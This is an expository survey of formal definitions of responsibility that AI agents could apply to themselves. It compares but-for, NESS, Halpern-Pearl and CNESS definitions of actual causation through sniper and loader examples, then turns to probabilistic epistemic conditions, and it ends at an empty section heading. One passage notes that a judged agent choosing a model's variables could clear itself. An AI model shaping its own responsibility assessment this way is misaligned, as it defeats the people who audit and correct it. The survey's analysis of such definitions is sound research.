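# Formal definitions of responsibility that artificial agents can apply to themselves

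## What a definition of responsibility must do, and the tools it uses

Roughly, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it could have foreseen this and chosen differently. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over every part of that definition. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and a few philosophers have been expressing the parts in mathematics, precisely enough that a program can check whether a particular agent, human or artificial, is responsible for a particular event. They borrow from causal models, which represent how one thing depends on another, and game theory, which represents what agents can bring about or prevent, alone or together. This work is of practical interest in cases such as accidents involving driverless cars. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) argue in *Responsibility of AI Systems* that courts will still decide who is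 responsible, but will need automated tools to help them reason about cases this complex.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) requires that people be able to apply a definition of responsibility to an AI system's decisions, and that the system be able to use the definition while making them.

Because people must be able to apply the definition to machines, it should assume little about what an agent is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) assume agents who can reflect on their own beliefs and desires and plan accordingly. Under that assumption, people would have to settle whether a driverless car reflects on anything before they could judge its responsibility. Beckers requires only that an agent have a set of possible actions and something that serves as its beliefs about their effects.

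For a system to use the definition, it must be in terms a program can compute with, and its inputs must be available before the act. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the marksman with the live bullets a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine 0. An inquest could use that result, but a marksman deciding whether to fire could not, because he doesn't know whether his bullets are live. He can work out only his expected degree of responsibility, 1/10, which Chockler and Halpern call his degree of blame. An agent that reasons about its own responsibility is always in the marksman's position, so its definition has to use probabilities. A natural use for such a definition, according to Beckers, is to have the system try to avoid becoming responsible for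 harmful outcomes.

### Responsibility for an outcome, and what it is not

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, liability to legal sanction, and moral responsibility. The formal definitions mostly concern one part of moral responsibility, responsibility for consequences rather than for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the difference with an example in which Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea. She is responsible for an action, ruining the tea, and for a consequence, the tea's being ruined.

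Causing a consequence is not enough to make someone responsible for it. If a hotel guest turns on a light and this causes a short circuit, nobody would hold the guest responsible. In ordinary speech, people can also be responsible for things they didn't cause. A ship's captain is responsible for everything that happens aboard, including things the captain had no part in. This responsibility comes with the office, so a definition that requires causation doesn't cover it. Beckers accepts this and leaves such cases out.

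Legal liability and moral responsibility have different standards. If a mild provocation drives an emotionally disturbed man to kill, a criminal court, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares him with a reasonable person and convicts him of murder, while a moral judgement might give weight to how few alternatives his condition left him. The gap is wider for machines because, as Porter and colleagues point out, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. A system that meets a formal definition of responsibility therefore does not become liable for anything by meeting it.

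For Beckers, an agent must be responsible for an outcome to deserve blame or praise for it, but can be responsible without deserving blame. In the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it kills one. A bystander who pulls the lever knowingly causes that one death, and so is responsible for it on Beckers's definition, but most people still think it reasonable to pull the lever. Judging whether a responsible agent is also to blame requires knowing how bad the outcome was, what it prevented, and how burdensome the alternatives would have been for the agent.

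Of the terms related to responsibility, "accountability" varies most in meaning. Braham and van Hees use it for the kind of responsibility they define, which makes someone a fit target for praise, blame or punishment over an outcome. They contrast it with attributability, which treats conduct as a sign of the agent's character and values. For example, we may think less of a person who wastes her talents without holding her accountable for it, because it is none of our business. Beckers uses "accountability" more broadly, for the whole discussion about who answers for AI systems once a society has adopted them. Assigning responsibility to a system is only one part of that discussion.

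Most of these judgements are backward-looking, meaning they concern something that has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the question "What is a person responsible for?" can also be about the future, and then it concerns duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child or an employee's duty to do a job. An AI system weighing its options also considers the future, but it does so by applying the backward-looking definition to events that have not happened yet, working out for each possible action whether it would be responsible if things went wrong. Computer scientists call this anticipation, and they use the term attribution when someone applies the definition after the event.

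### The common schema and its circular clause

Beckers fits his own definition and its main rivals into one schema. An agent who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if:

1. the agent had control over the action (the control condition);
2. the action caused the outcome (the causal condition);
3. the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by performing some other action (the epistemic condition).

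Beckers assumes that an AI system has control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program. Porter and colleagues would not accept this assumption, since in their view AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. The causal condition needs a definition of cause, and there are several competing ones.

The epistemic condition is circular because it uses the word that the schema is supposed to define. To determine whether an agent is responsible, one has to know whether it believed it could have avoided being responsible, and understanding that belief already requires the definition. A program that evaluated the condition as written would call itself forever. Anyone who uses the schema therefore has to replace this condition with one that does not mention responsibility.

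One candidate condition for responsibility is that the agent believed another action would not have led to the outcome. A weaker one is that the agent believed another action would not have *caused* the outcome. The two often agree, but they differ when two snipers shoot the same victim at the same instant, each bullet is fatal on its own, and each sniper is certain that the other will fire. Neither believes that holding fire would save the victim, so neither is responsible under the stronger condition. Each can still believe that he would not be a cause of the death if he held fire, so both can still be responsible under the weaker condition.

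The published definitions use graded versions of these two conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether another action would have made the outcome less probable. Braham and van Hees, in Beckers's translation of their account, ask whether another action would have been less likely to cause it. Both versions remove the circularity. If an agent is responsible only when it failed to minimise some probability, then an agent who believes it could have minimised that probability also believes it could have avoided responsibility, as the schema requires.

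The clause can also be about either what the agent believed or what it could do. Braham and van Hees require an autonomous choice, a causal contribution, and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, so they use ability in place of belief. They can do this because they assume that everyone knows what follows from every combination of actions and is ignorant only of what the others will do. Without that assumption, an agent may have an alternative it sees no reason to take, or believe it has an alternative when it has none. Dastani and Yazdanpanah give an example of the first, in which a driverless car turns right and hits a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from its sensors. The car could have turned left but had no reason to. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) gives an example of the second. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware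 that Black would make him do it if he wavered. Black never has to intervene, and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. A definition based on belief can agree with Frankfurt, but one based on ability is harder to reconcile with his conclusion because Jones could not have done otherwise.

### Causal models

The two snipers are enough to show how a causal model works. Let A₁ be 1 if the first sniper shoots and 0 if he does not, let A₂ record the same for the second sniper, and let V be 1 if the victim dies. One equation covers the scene:

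V = A₁ ∨ A₂

The sign ∨ means "or", so the victim dies if at least one sniper shoots. A causal model is a set of variables with equations like this one. *Endogenous* variables get their values inside the model. *Exogenous* variables represent outside factors that the model does not explain, such as the orders or moods that lead each sniper to shoot. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. Because these models exclude circular dependence, a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. For example, in the context where both snipers have decided to shoot, A₁ = A₂ = V = 1.

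An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets the other equations run as before. Making the first sniper hold fire is written A₁ ← 0. In the context where both shoot, this intervention leaves V at 1, since the second sniper still fires. Setting both A₁ ← 0 and A₂ ← 0 brings V down to 0. A machine can therefore compute whether the victim would have lived if the first sniper had not fired, and the answer is no. The same is true for the second sniper. Neither shot made a difference by itself, yet hardly anyone would say that neither sniper caused the death. Much of the work in defining causes goes into examples like this.

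The model so far describes the facts, which the agents may not know. An *epistemic state* represents what an agent believes before it acts. It consists of a set of possible situations, each a causal model with a context, and a probability for each situation. Suppose the first sniper thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the second, who often hesitates, will shoot. He then believes the victim will die with probability 1 if he fires and 0.1 if he does not, so his shot adds 0.9 to the probability of death. The second sniper thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the first will shoot, so he believes his own shot adds only 0.1. If both shoot, the causal facts are symmetrical, and only their epistemic states could make one more responsible than the other. Beckers thinks they do, and assigns the first sniper a higher degree of responsibility.

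An epistemic state can also include uncertainty about how the world works. A sniper who is unsure whether his rifle is loaded gives some probability to a model in which the equation is just V = A₂. The epistemic state also need not be the one the agent was actually in. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient because the doctor did not know that it was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They observe that in legal argument, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what he knew. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a *utility function*, which gives a number to every way the world could turn out according to how much the agent wants it. They need it for intention, because they test whether an agent intended an outcome by working out what it would have done if its action had made no difference to that outcome.

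### Games

A game describes the same scene in terms of what the agents can do. Each player has a set of *strategies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player, and an outcome function assigns an outcome to every profile. If the snipers choose simultaneously, a strategy is just an action, and there are four profiles. The victim survives in one of them, and the outcome function is again the equation V = A₁ ∨ A₂.

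When agents act in turn, strategies are no longer the same as actions. If the second sniper sees what the first one does before choosing, he still has two actions but now has four strategies: always shoot, never shoot, copy the first sniper, or do the opposite. Either always shooting or doing the opposite guarantees a death.

A *coalition* is a group of players who choose their strategies together. In the simultaneous game, either sniper alone can guarantee the victim's death, but only the coalition of both can guarantee his survival. Games are good at representing who can ensure what against whom, but less good at representing how an outcome came about. Beckers objects that the simple games of Braham and van Hees leave out intermediate steps, so they cannot represent the case in which the first bullet fells the victim and the second passes over him.

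*Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Dastani, 2025) connects the two tools by presenting a way to turn a causal model into a game and a theorem linking the two. Under the theorem, a set of actions is a *but-for cause* of an outcome, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without them, exactly when the agents who control those actions have a joint strategy that avoids the outcome while everyone else does what they actually did. Suppose only the first sniper fired. Given that the second held back, the first could have spared the victim by holding back as well. But he had no strategy that would have spared the victim *whatever* the second did. Whether he "could have prevented" the death therefore depends on whether the second sniper's action is held fixed, and the literature contains definitions of both kinds.

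Games can include chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two driverless cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. If both brake, one fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, so a 0.12 chance of a crash remains, which no choice of strategy can remove. Strategies in this model can also be random, assigning a probability to each action in each state.

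Whichever tool one uses, someone has to decide what goes into it. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a puzzle about the Queen of England. A neighbour promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen did not water it either, so if the neighbour's omission was a cause, hers seems to be one too. They answer that the Queen is not a player in the game. That is sensible, but it means that whoever defines the game makes part of the judgement about responsibility before doing any mathematics.

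### Who added what

In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible only for what he could have avoided doing, which he named the principle of alternate possibilities. Computer scientists often cite the paper for the principle and not for his argument that it is false. Dastani's lecture lists the principle as Frankfurt's own view, and *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) builds its definition on "Frankfurt's principle". *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) does the same, with a footnote on Frankfurt's doubts.

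In 2004, Chockler and Halpern made causation a matter of degree and deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. Braham and Van Hees published *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* in 2012. It gives a game-theoretic account of avoidance potential, their term for the reasonable demand that the agent should have acted otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added degrees of blameworthiness and a definition of intention in 2018, and Beckers recombined the causal and epistemic conditions in 2023.

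A separate line of research, based on strategies, goes back to 2013, when Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani tied a group's responsibility to whether it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) introduced degrees of responsibility for both individuals and groups in games with an order of play. In 2026, Mu and Najib divided responsibility among players in games with chance, and Mohsen and Naumov asked how to distribute control over a sequence of decisions so that at least a given number of agents are responsible for every harmful result.

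## When an action counts as a cause

A program that checks the causal condition needs a definition of *actual causation*, the causal relation between particular events. "His shot killed her" is a claim about actual causation, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim and needs a different analysis. Researchers have spent more than two decades proposing definitions of actual causation and refuting them with counterexamples. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which reviews this work, some now argue against looking for a single correct definition.

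Four definitions matter most for responsibility. The but-for test comes from the law, and the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test in the 1980s as an alternative to it. Halpern and Pearl's definition, HP for short, extends the but-for test, and Beckers's CNESS definition restricts the NESS test. Five cases are enough to tell them apart (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

1. *Simultaneous shots.* Two snipers fire together and each bullet is fatal. V = A₁ ∨ A₂, with A₁ = A₂ = 1.
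2. *Late preemption.* Both fire, but the first sniper's bullet arrives first. The victim falls and the second bullet passes overhead. H₁ and H₂ record whether each bullet hits: V = H₁ ∨ H₂, H₁ = A₁, H₂ = A₂ ∧ ¬H₁.
3. *Held fire.* The equations are those of late preemption, but the first sniper does not shoot and the second sniper's bullet kills. A₁ = H₁ = 0 and A₂ = H₂ = V = 1.
4. *Loader.* A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C does: A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.
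5. *Loader with backup.* Everyone acts as in Loader, but C fires only because B does not: C = ¬B.

When the snipers shoot at the same time, both seem to be causes of the death. In the other cases, intuitively, only the person whose bullet kills the victim is a cause.

In the definitions, (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in causal model M and context u, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention that sets X to x′.

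### The but-for test

X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in (M, u) if:

1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ Y = y (both actually happened);
2. for some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] Y ≠ y (a different action would have avoided the outcome).

With simultaneous shots, neither sniper is a cause, because the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway. In late preemption, A₁ ← 0 makes H₁ = 0, but the second bullet then hits, so V is still 1. A₂ ← 0 doesn't change V either, because the first bullet still kills the victim. Under the test, neither action is a cause, even though one of the shots hit.

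It does better in other cases. In the held-fire case, setting A₂ to 0 saves the victim and setting A₁ to 1 does not, so only the second sniper is a cause. In both Loader cases, setting C to 0 saves the prisoner and setting A to 0 does not.

The but-for test misses some causes, but later definitions still count the ones it finds. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under HP, and Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, proves the same for NESS and CNESS.

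### The NESS test

Under Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions is enough for the outcome only when that condition is included. It still counts as a cause if another set would have been enough without it.

In Beckers's version, a set of values X = x is *sufficient* for Y = y if it guarantees Y = y whatever the other variables do. That is, for every setting z of the remaining variables Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, Z ← z] Y = y. Then X = x *directly* NESS-causes Y = y if there are values W = w such that:

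1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ W = w ∧ Y = y (all of this actually happened);
2. X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y;
3. W = w alone is not sufficient for Y = y.

When the snipers fire simultaneously, W can be empty. A₁ = 1 is sufficient for V = 1, but the empty set is not, since the victim survives if nobody fires. The same reasoning applies to the second sniper, so each sniper's shot is a direct NESS cause.

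Direct NESS-causation is not enough to handle late preemption. A₁ = 1 is not sufficient for V = 1, because sufficiency must hold "whatever the other variables do", including when H₁ = H₂ = 0 and both bullets miss. Any sufficient set of actual conditions must include H₁ = 1, which is sufficient by itself, so A₁ = 1 is never a necessary member. X = x NESS-causes Y = y *along a path* p if each value on the path directly NESS-causes the next, starting with X = x and ending with Y = y. The first sniper causes the death through the chain A₁ = 1, H₁ = 1, V = 1. The second sniper starts no chain, because his bullet misses and H₁ = 1 is sufficient for the miss. A one-equation game like those of Braham and van Hees would contain only V = A₁ ∨ A₂, which would wrongly make the second sniper a cause as well.

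Chains create a new problem in the held fire example. The first sniper does not shoot (A₁ = 0), which is sufficient for the first bullet not to hit (H₁ = 0). The second sniper's shot (A₂ = 1) is not sufficient on its own for the second bullet to hit (H₂ = 1), because a first bullet would have made the second one miss, but it is sufficient together with H₁ = 0. The second bullet's hit is sufficient for the victim's death (V = 1). The first sniper's not shooting is therefore a NESS cause of the death.

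Beckers shows how this can lead to a wrong verdict about responsibility. Suppose the first sniper mistakes his rifle for a flare gun and believes that firing it would warn the victim to duck. He believes he could have made the death less likely, which satisfies the epistemic condition. Under a definition of responsibility that used NESS, he would be responsible for a death he did nothing to bring about.

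The loader, A, is not a NESS cause in either Loader case. C = 1 is sufficient by itself for the prisoner's death, and A = 1 and B = 0 are not sufficient without it, so A's loading is never a necessary part of a sufficient set. In Loader with backup, however, B's holding fire is a NESS cause, because B = 0 leads to C = 1, which leads to D = 1. This is the held-fire problem again, since the prisoner would also have died if B had shot.

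### The HP definition

HP asks the but-for question while keeping some of the other facts as they were. Halpern and Pearl published the first version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern's 2015 paper introduced the modified version that most recent work uses. In that version, **X** = **x**, which may be one action or several together, is a cause of Y = y if:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ **X** = **x** ∧ Y = y (both actually happened);
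- AC2: there is a set of variables **W**, with actual values **w**, and an alternative setting **x**′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [**X** ← **x**′, **W** ← **w**] Y ≠ y;
- AC3: **X** is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In late preemption, the first sniper's shot satisfies AC2 and is a cause. The second bullet actually missed, and if we hold that fact fixed (H₂ = 0) and set A₁ ← 0, neither bullet hits and V = 0. The second sniper's shot fails AC2 because the first bullet kills the victim whatever he does, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change this. In held fire, the sniper who held fire is not a cause, because setting A₁ ← 1 never saves the victim. The second bullet hits if we hold either H₁ = 0 or H₂ = 1 fixed, and the first bullet hits if we hold neither.

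The Loader case already led to one revision of HP. The 2001 version let **W** take values it did not actually have, so one could suppose that B had shot and C had not. The prisoner's death would then depend on A's loading, so A counted as a cause. Hopkins and Pearl pointed this out in 2003, and the 2005 version added a requirement to rule it out. The 2015 version rules it out more simply, by allowing only actual values. With B = 0 and C = 1, the prisoner dies whether or not A loads. A cannot be part of a larger cause either. That cause would have to include C = 1, which is a cause by itself, so AC3 would remove A.

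In 2023 Beckers again used the Loader case against HP, this time with C as a backup who fires only if B does not shoot. Setting A ← 0 alone does not save the prisoner, because C still fires. Setting B ← 1 alone does not either, because B's gun is loaded. Making both changes leaves B's gun unloaded and keeps C from firing, so D = 0. HP therefore counts A = 1 ∧ B = 0 as a minimal cause, and A's loading as part of it. Beckers objects that A did exactly what he did in the original case and B still did not shoot, so the reason C fired should not implicate A.

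### When only a set of agents is the cause

Simultaneous shots also give a joint cause under HP. Setting A₁ to 0 leaves V at 1. The only fact available to hold fixed is A₂ = 1, and holding it fixed still leaves V at 1. Setting both actions to 0 saves the victim. The cause is therefore A₁ = 1 ∧ A₂ = 1, and each shot is only *part of a cause*.

If the causal condition required a complete cause, neither sniper could be held responsible individually, only the pair. Beckers's translation of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account avoids this by counting each part of a cause as a cause. Halpern also observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under his definition.

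The distinction between a complete cause and part of one is still useful. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a complete cause, because either could have prevented the deaths by not dumping. If 50 kilograms was enough, the companies are a joint cause, and each is only part of it. If it took 80, company A is the only cause and company B is not even part of one, although Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor.

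A joint cause can also leave out some of the people who contributed. In an example Halpern takes from Livengood, a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Eight supporters would have had to vote the other way to reverse the result, so under HP each of the 24,310 possible sets of eight supporters is a cause. Every supporter belongs to some of these sets, but there is no unique cause, and HP does not specify how to divide responsibility among the 17.

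If every agent acts independently and an extra contribution can never prevent the outcome, an action is part of an HP cause exactly when it is a NESS cause. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing accidents in systems of several autonomous agents, proves a result of this kind for what it calls monotone models. To prevent the outcome, agents must break every sufficient set at once, so an HP cause contains at least one member of each set. The snipers' sufficient sets are {A₁ = 1} and {A₂ = 1}, so their joint cause contains both shots. Loader with backup is not monotone, because B's shot would both complete A's contribution and cancel C's.

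### The CNESS definition

Beckers designed CNESS, short for counterfactual NESS, to remove the sniper who held fire from the list of causes. In an earlier definition, Beckers and Joost Vennekens tried to do this by also requiring that some alternative action would *not* have been a NESS cause of the outcome. That requirement excludes the sniper who held fire, because he would also have been a NESS cause if he had shot. But it also excludes the killer in late preemption, because if he had held fire, he would have been a NESS cause by the strange chain described above.

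CNESS compares the paths instead. X = x CNESS-causes Y = y if:

1. X = x NESS-causes Y = y along some path p in (M, u);
2. there is an alternative x′ such that, after the intervention X ← x′, X = x′ does not NESS-cause Y = y along p or any subpath of p.

A subpath of p is a path that uses only variables in p, though not necessarily all of them. The second clause is included because if the alternative would have needed a variable outside p, the action affected how the outcome came about, even if it didn't affect whether it came about.

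In late preemption, the first sniper's shot causes the death along the path {A₁, H₁, V}. If he had held fire, he would have caused it along {A₁, H₁, H₂, V}. Because this path includes H₂, it is not a subset of the actual path, so his shot is a CNESS cause. In held fire, the actual and alternative paths are reversed. Beckers points out that the alternative path is now a subset of the actual one, so the first sniper is not a CNESS cause. With simultaneous shots, a sniper who held fire would not be a NESS cause along any path, because the other shot would be sufficient alone. Both snipers are therefore CNESS causes.

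The loader is not a NESS cause in either Loader case, so he cannot be a CNESS cause. B's holding fire in Loader with backup is not a CNESS cause either. Holding fire causes the death along {B, C, D}, but if B had shot, his shot would have caused the death along {B, D}.

| Case and agent | But-for | Direct NESS | NESS along a path | HP | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous shots: either sniper | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes |
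| Late preemption: first sniper | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late preemption: second sniper | No | No | No | No | No |
| Held fire: first sniper, who does not shoot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Held fire: second sniper, who shoots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loader: A, who loads B's gun | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loader with backup: A, who loads B's gun | No | No | No | Part of a cause | No |
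| Loader with backup: B, who does not shoot | No | No | Yes | Part of a cause | No |
| Both Loader cases: C, who shoots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over HP

Researchers disagree about which of these tests a definition of responsibility should use, and about how much the choice matters. Braham and van Hees use NESS in their account. According to slides published by Responsible Intelligent Systems (2019), a research project at Utrecht, they agreed that the causal condition should really use HP, but said that their game-theoretic NESS was good enough for the examples they discuss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use HP, and say that another definition based on counterfactuals, such as Wright's, could replace it without affecting the rest of their definitions.

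That is true of their degree of blameworthiness and their definition of intention, neither of which mentions causes. But a judgement of responsibility also requires the causal condition, so changing the definition of cause can change the judgement. If the loader in Loader with backup expected B to shoot, he meets the epistemic condition, and whether he is responsible for the prisoner's death depends only on whether we use HP or CNESS.

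Beckers takes a second counterexample from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book on causation. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in murdering someone. They all shoot at once, and any one bullet would have killed. With one follower, the equations are V = L ∨ G and G = L, where V is the victim's death, L is the leader shooting and G is the follower shooting. If the leader does not shoot (L ← 0), the victim survives, because the follower would not have shot without the order. The leader is therefore a complete cause by himself. The victim still dies if only the follower does not shoot (G ← 0), and AC3 removes the follower from any set that includes the leader. Only the leader is a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". Under CNESS, the follower is a cause too.

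In defense of HP, Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. He has repeatedly revised his own definition in response to counterexamples. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives a version based on Wright's test, along with conditions under which it agrees with HP. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

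The most important reply is that HP's verdicts depend on the variables in the model, so a poor choice of variables can produce a poor verdict. This reply applies to both of Beckers's counterexamples. In Loader with backup, we can add a variable F for whether B's gun goes off, so that F = A ∧ B and D = F ∨ C. B's gun did not go off, so HP can keep F = 0. Then B ← 1 stops C from firing and the prisoner lives. B's holding fire is now a complete cause, and under AC3 the loader is no longer part of any cause. In the gang case, the variable L combines the leader's order and the leader's shot. If the order has its own variable O, with L = O and G = O, the two shots become a joint cause, and the follower is part of a cause, just like either sniper in simultaneous shots.

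CNESS has the advantage of matching intuition about the loader and the follower in both the original and revised models. But its results can still depend on which variables a model includes. Adding F makes B's holding fire a CNESS cause, because B's shot would have worked through F, which is outside the path {B, C, D}.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The same freedom to choose variables lets a modeller clear someone who is plainly involved. Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, which has the same structure as the simultaneous shots. Suppose we add a variable to the snipers' model, S₂ = ¬A₁ ∧ A₂, for "only the second sniper fires", and write V = A₁ ∨ S₂. The victim still dies exactly when at least one sniper fires. But holding S₂ at 0 now makes the first sniper a complete cause under HP, and the second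 sniper is no longer part of any cause. CNESS also clears the second sniper. Halpern considers this a feature, because the variables in a model show which differences the modeller cares about. It is a weakness for judging responsibility, especially if the agent being judged chose the variables.

Extra detail can also bring back the error that CNESS was meant to remove. In held fire, we can add a variable K₁ for whether the first bullet leaves a fatal wound, so that K₁ = H₁ and V = K₁ ∨ H₂, without changing the story. If the first sniper had fired, he would now have caused the death along {A₁, H₁, K₁, V}. Because K₁ is not on his actual path, the sniper who held fire is a CNESS cause. He is also an HP cause, because if K₁ is kept at 0 and A₁ is set to 1, the first bullet hits without leaving a fatal wound, the second misses, and the victim survives.

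Halpern handles cases like this one by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring any that are less normal than what actually happened. In one of his examples, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives anyway. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If each track has its own variable, it is a cause, because HP allows setting the switch to the left while keeping the train off the left track. The ranking rules this out because a train that fails to follow the switch is abnormal, as is a bullet that hits without wounding. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) allows such restrictions by making the set of facts that can be kept fixed a parameter of the definition. However, a causal model does not contain a ranking, so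 someone still has to supply it.

Beckers has since tried to stop relying on intuitions about examples. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) starts from the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be communicating and learning how a system works. On his account, someone uncertain of a model should also consider simpler versions with some arrows removed, where chance replaces the missing influence. An action is a cause if, in some permitted simplification, a different action *might* have avoided the outcome. In late preemption, one can remove the arrow from H₂ to V. The victim still certainly dies if the first bullet hits, but may or may not die if it does not. Had the first sniper held fire, the victim might have lived, so his shot is a cause.

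The new definition also avoids a flaw in Beckers's definition from *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), under which adding a variable for a thrower's accuracy could make her failure to throw count as a cause. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) compares seven successive definitions by the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, and argues that their conflicting results undermine all seven.

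### Switches and backups

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, argue that HP, CNESS and Beckers's 2025 definition share a fault. Suppose a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, and a light is on if either circuit is live: C₁ = S, C₂ = ¬S, Y = C₁ ∨ C₂. The light is on in either switch position, so Lee and Bareinboim think the position should not count as a cause, but it does under all three definitions. Under HP, it is a cause because the light goes out if the switch is moved while the second circuit is held dead. Under CNESS, it is a cause because the other position would have lit the light through a circuit outside the actual path. The same fault appears in the held-fire model with the added wound variable.

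Their own definition lets one vary other facts only if the action being tested does not affect them. It also requires every step between the action and the outcome to be a cause, and the alternative action must not pass the same tests of dependence and production. Moving the switch changes both circuits, so there are no other facts one may vary, and moving the switch is not a cause.

The definition is faster to apply, which helps a system that must judge its own actions. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single action is an HP cause is NP-complete, so a program can quickly check a proposed set **W** but may have to search through many to find one that works. In Lee and Bareinboim's tests on random models, their programs for HP and CNESS exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The method for their own definition typically took under a second with 20 variables, provided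 that no variable depended directly on more than three others. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) instead uses the simplicity of HP's 2015 version to list every cause of an outcome more quickly.

However, some killings have the same equations as a switch. Beckers uses an example from Christopher Hitchcock in which a trainee assassin shoots a victim, while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim dies if either the trainee or the supervisor shoots (V = T ∨ S), and the supervisor shoots only if the trainee doesn't (S = ¬T). HP and CNESS make the trainee's shot a cause. Lee and Bareinboim's definition does not, because the victim would have died either way and the supervisor's action depends on the trainee's. The same is true of Frankfurt's Jones if his act is a murder, since Black would have made him kill if he had wavered. A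 modeller who foresees the problem can restore the usual verdict under Lee and Bareinboim's definition by having the outcome record *who* fired the fatal shot, or by treating the backup's decision as a free act that the first agent does not determine.

For responsibility, missing a cause is usually worse than wrongly counting something as one. The causal condition is necessary, so if a definition of cause excludes Jones, no later condition can make him responsible. Something wrongly counted as a cause may still fail the epistemic condition. An engineer who knows that both tracks lead to the same station has no reason to think the other setting would have changed the outcome or her part in it. But this safeguard works only if the agent's beliefs are roughly right. The sniper who mistook his rifle for a flare gun believed that firing would save the victim, so with the wound variable in the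 model, even Beckers's definition makes him responsible for the death.

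## What the agent must believe or foresee

The main published definitions replace the circular clause in the common schema with a comparison of probabilities. They compare what the agent did, a, with an alternative, a′, using two numbers from the agent's epistemic state before it acted:

- P(a) is the probability that the outcome happens if the agent does a.
- Q(a) is the probability that the agent causes the outcome by doing a.

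P(a) is the sum of the probabilities of all situations the agent considers possible in which the outcome happens after the intervention A ← a. Q(a) is the same sum, restricted to situations in which a is a cause of the outcome. Q(a) can never exceed P(a), because a can cause the outcome only in situations where the outcome happens.

An agent that did a meets the epistemic condition if there is some alternative a′ for which:

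- Braham and van Hees: Q(a) > Q(a′)
- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: P(a) > P(a′)
- Beckers: P(a) > P(a′), or else P(a) = P(a′) and Q(a) > Q(a′)

To be responsible, the agent must have failed to minimise either its chance of causing the outcome or the chance of the outcome itself. Beckers puts the chance of the outcome first and uses the chance of causing it only to break ties.

The first formula is Beckers's translation. In their 2009 account, Braham and van Hees count possibilities without weighting them by probability. A strategy's *avoidance potential* is the number of combinations of opponents' moves in which the agent would not be a cause of the outcome, counting only combinations that rational opponents might make. An agent who caused the outcome is responsible for it if some reasonable alternative strategy had a higher avoidance potential.

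### A bomb and a firing squad

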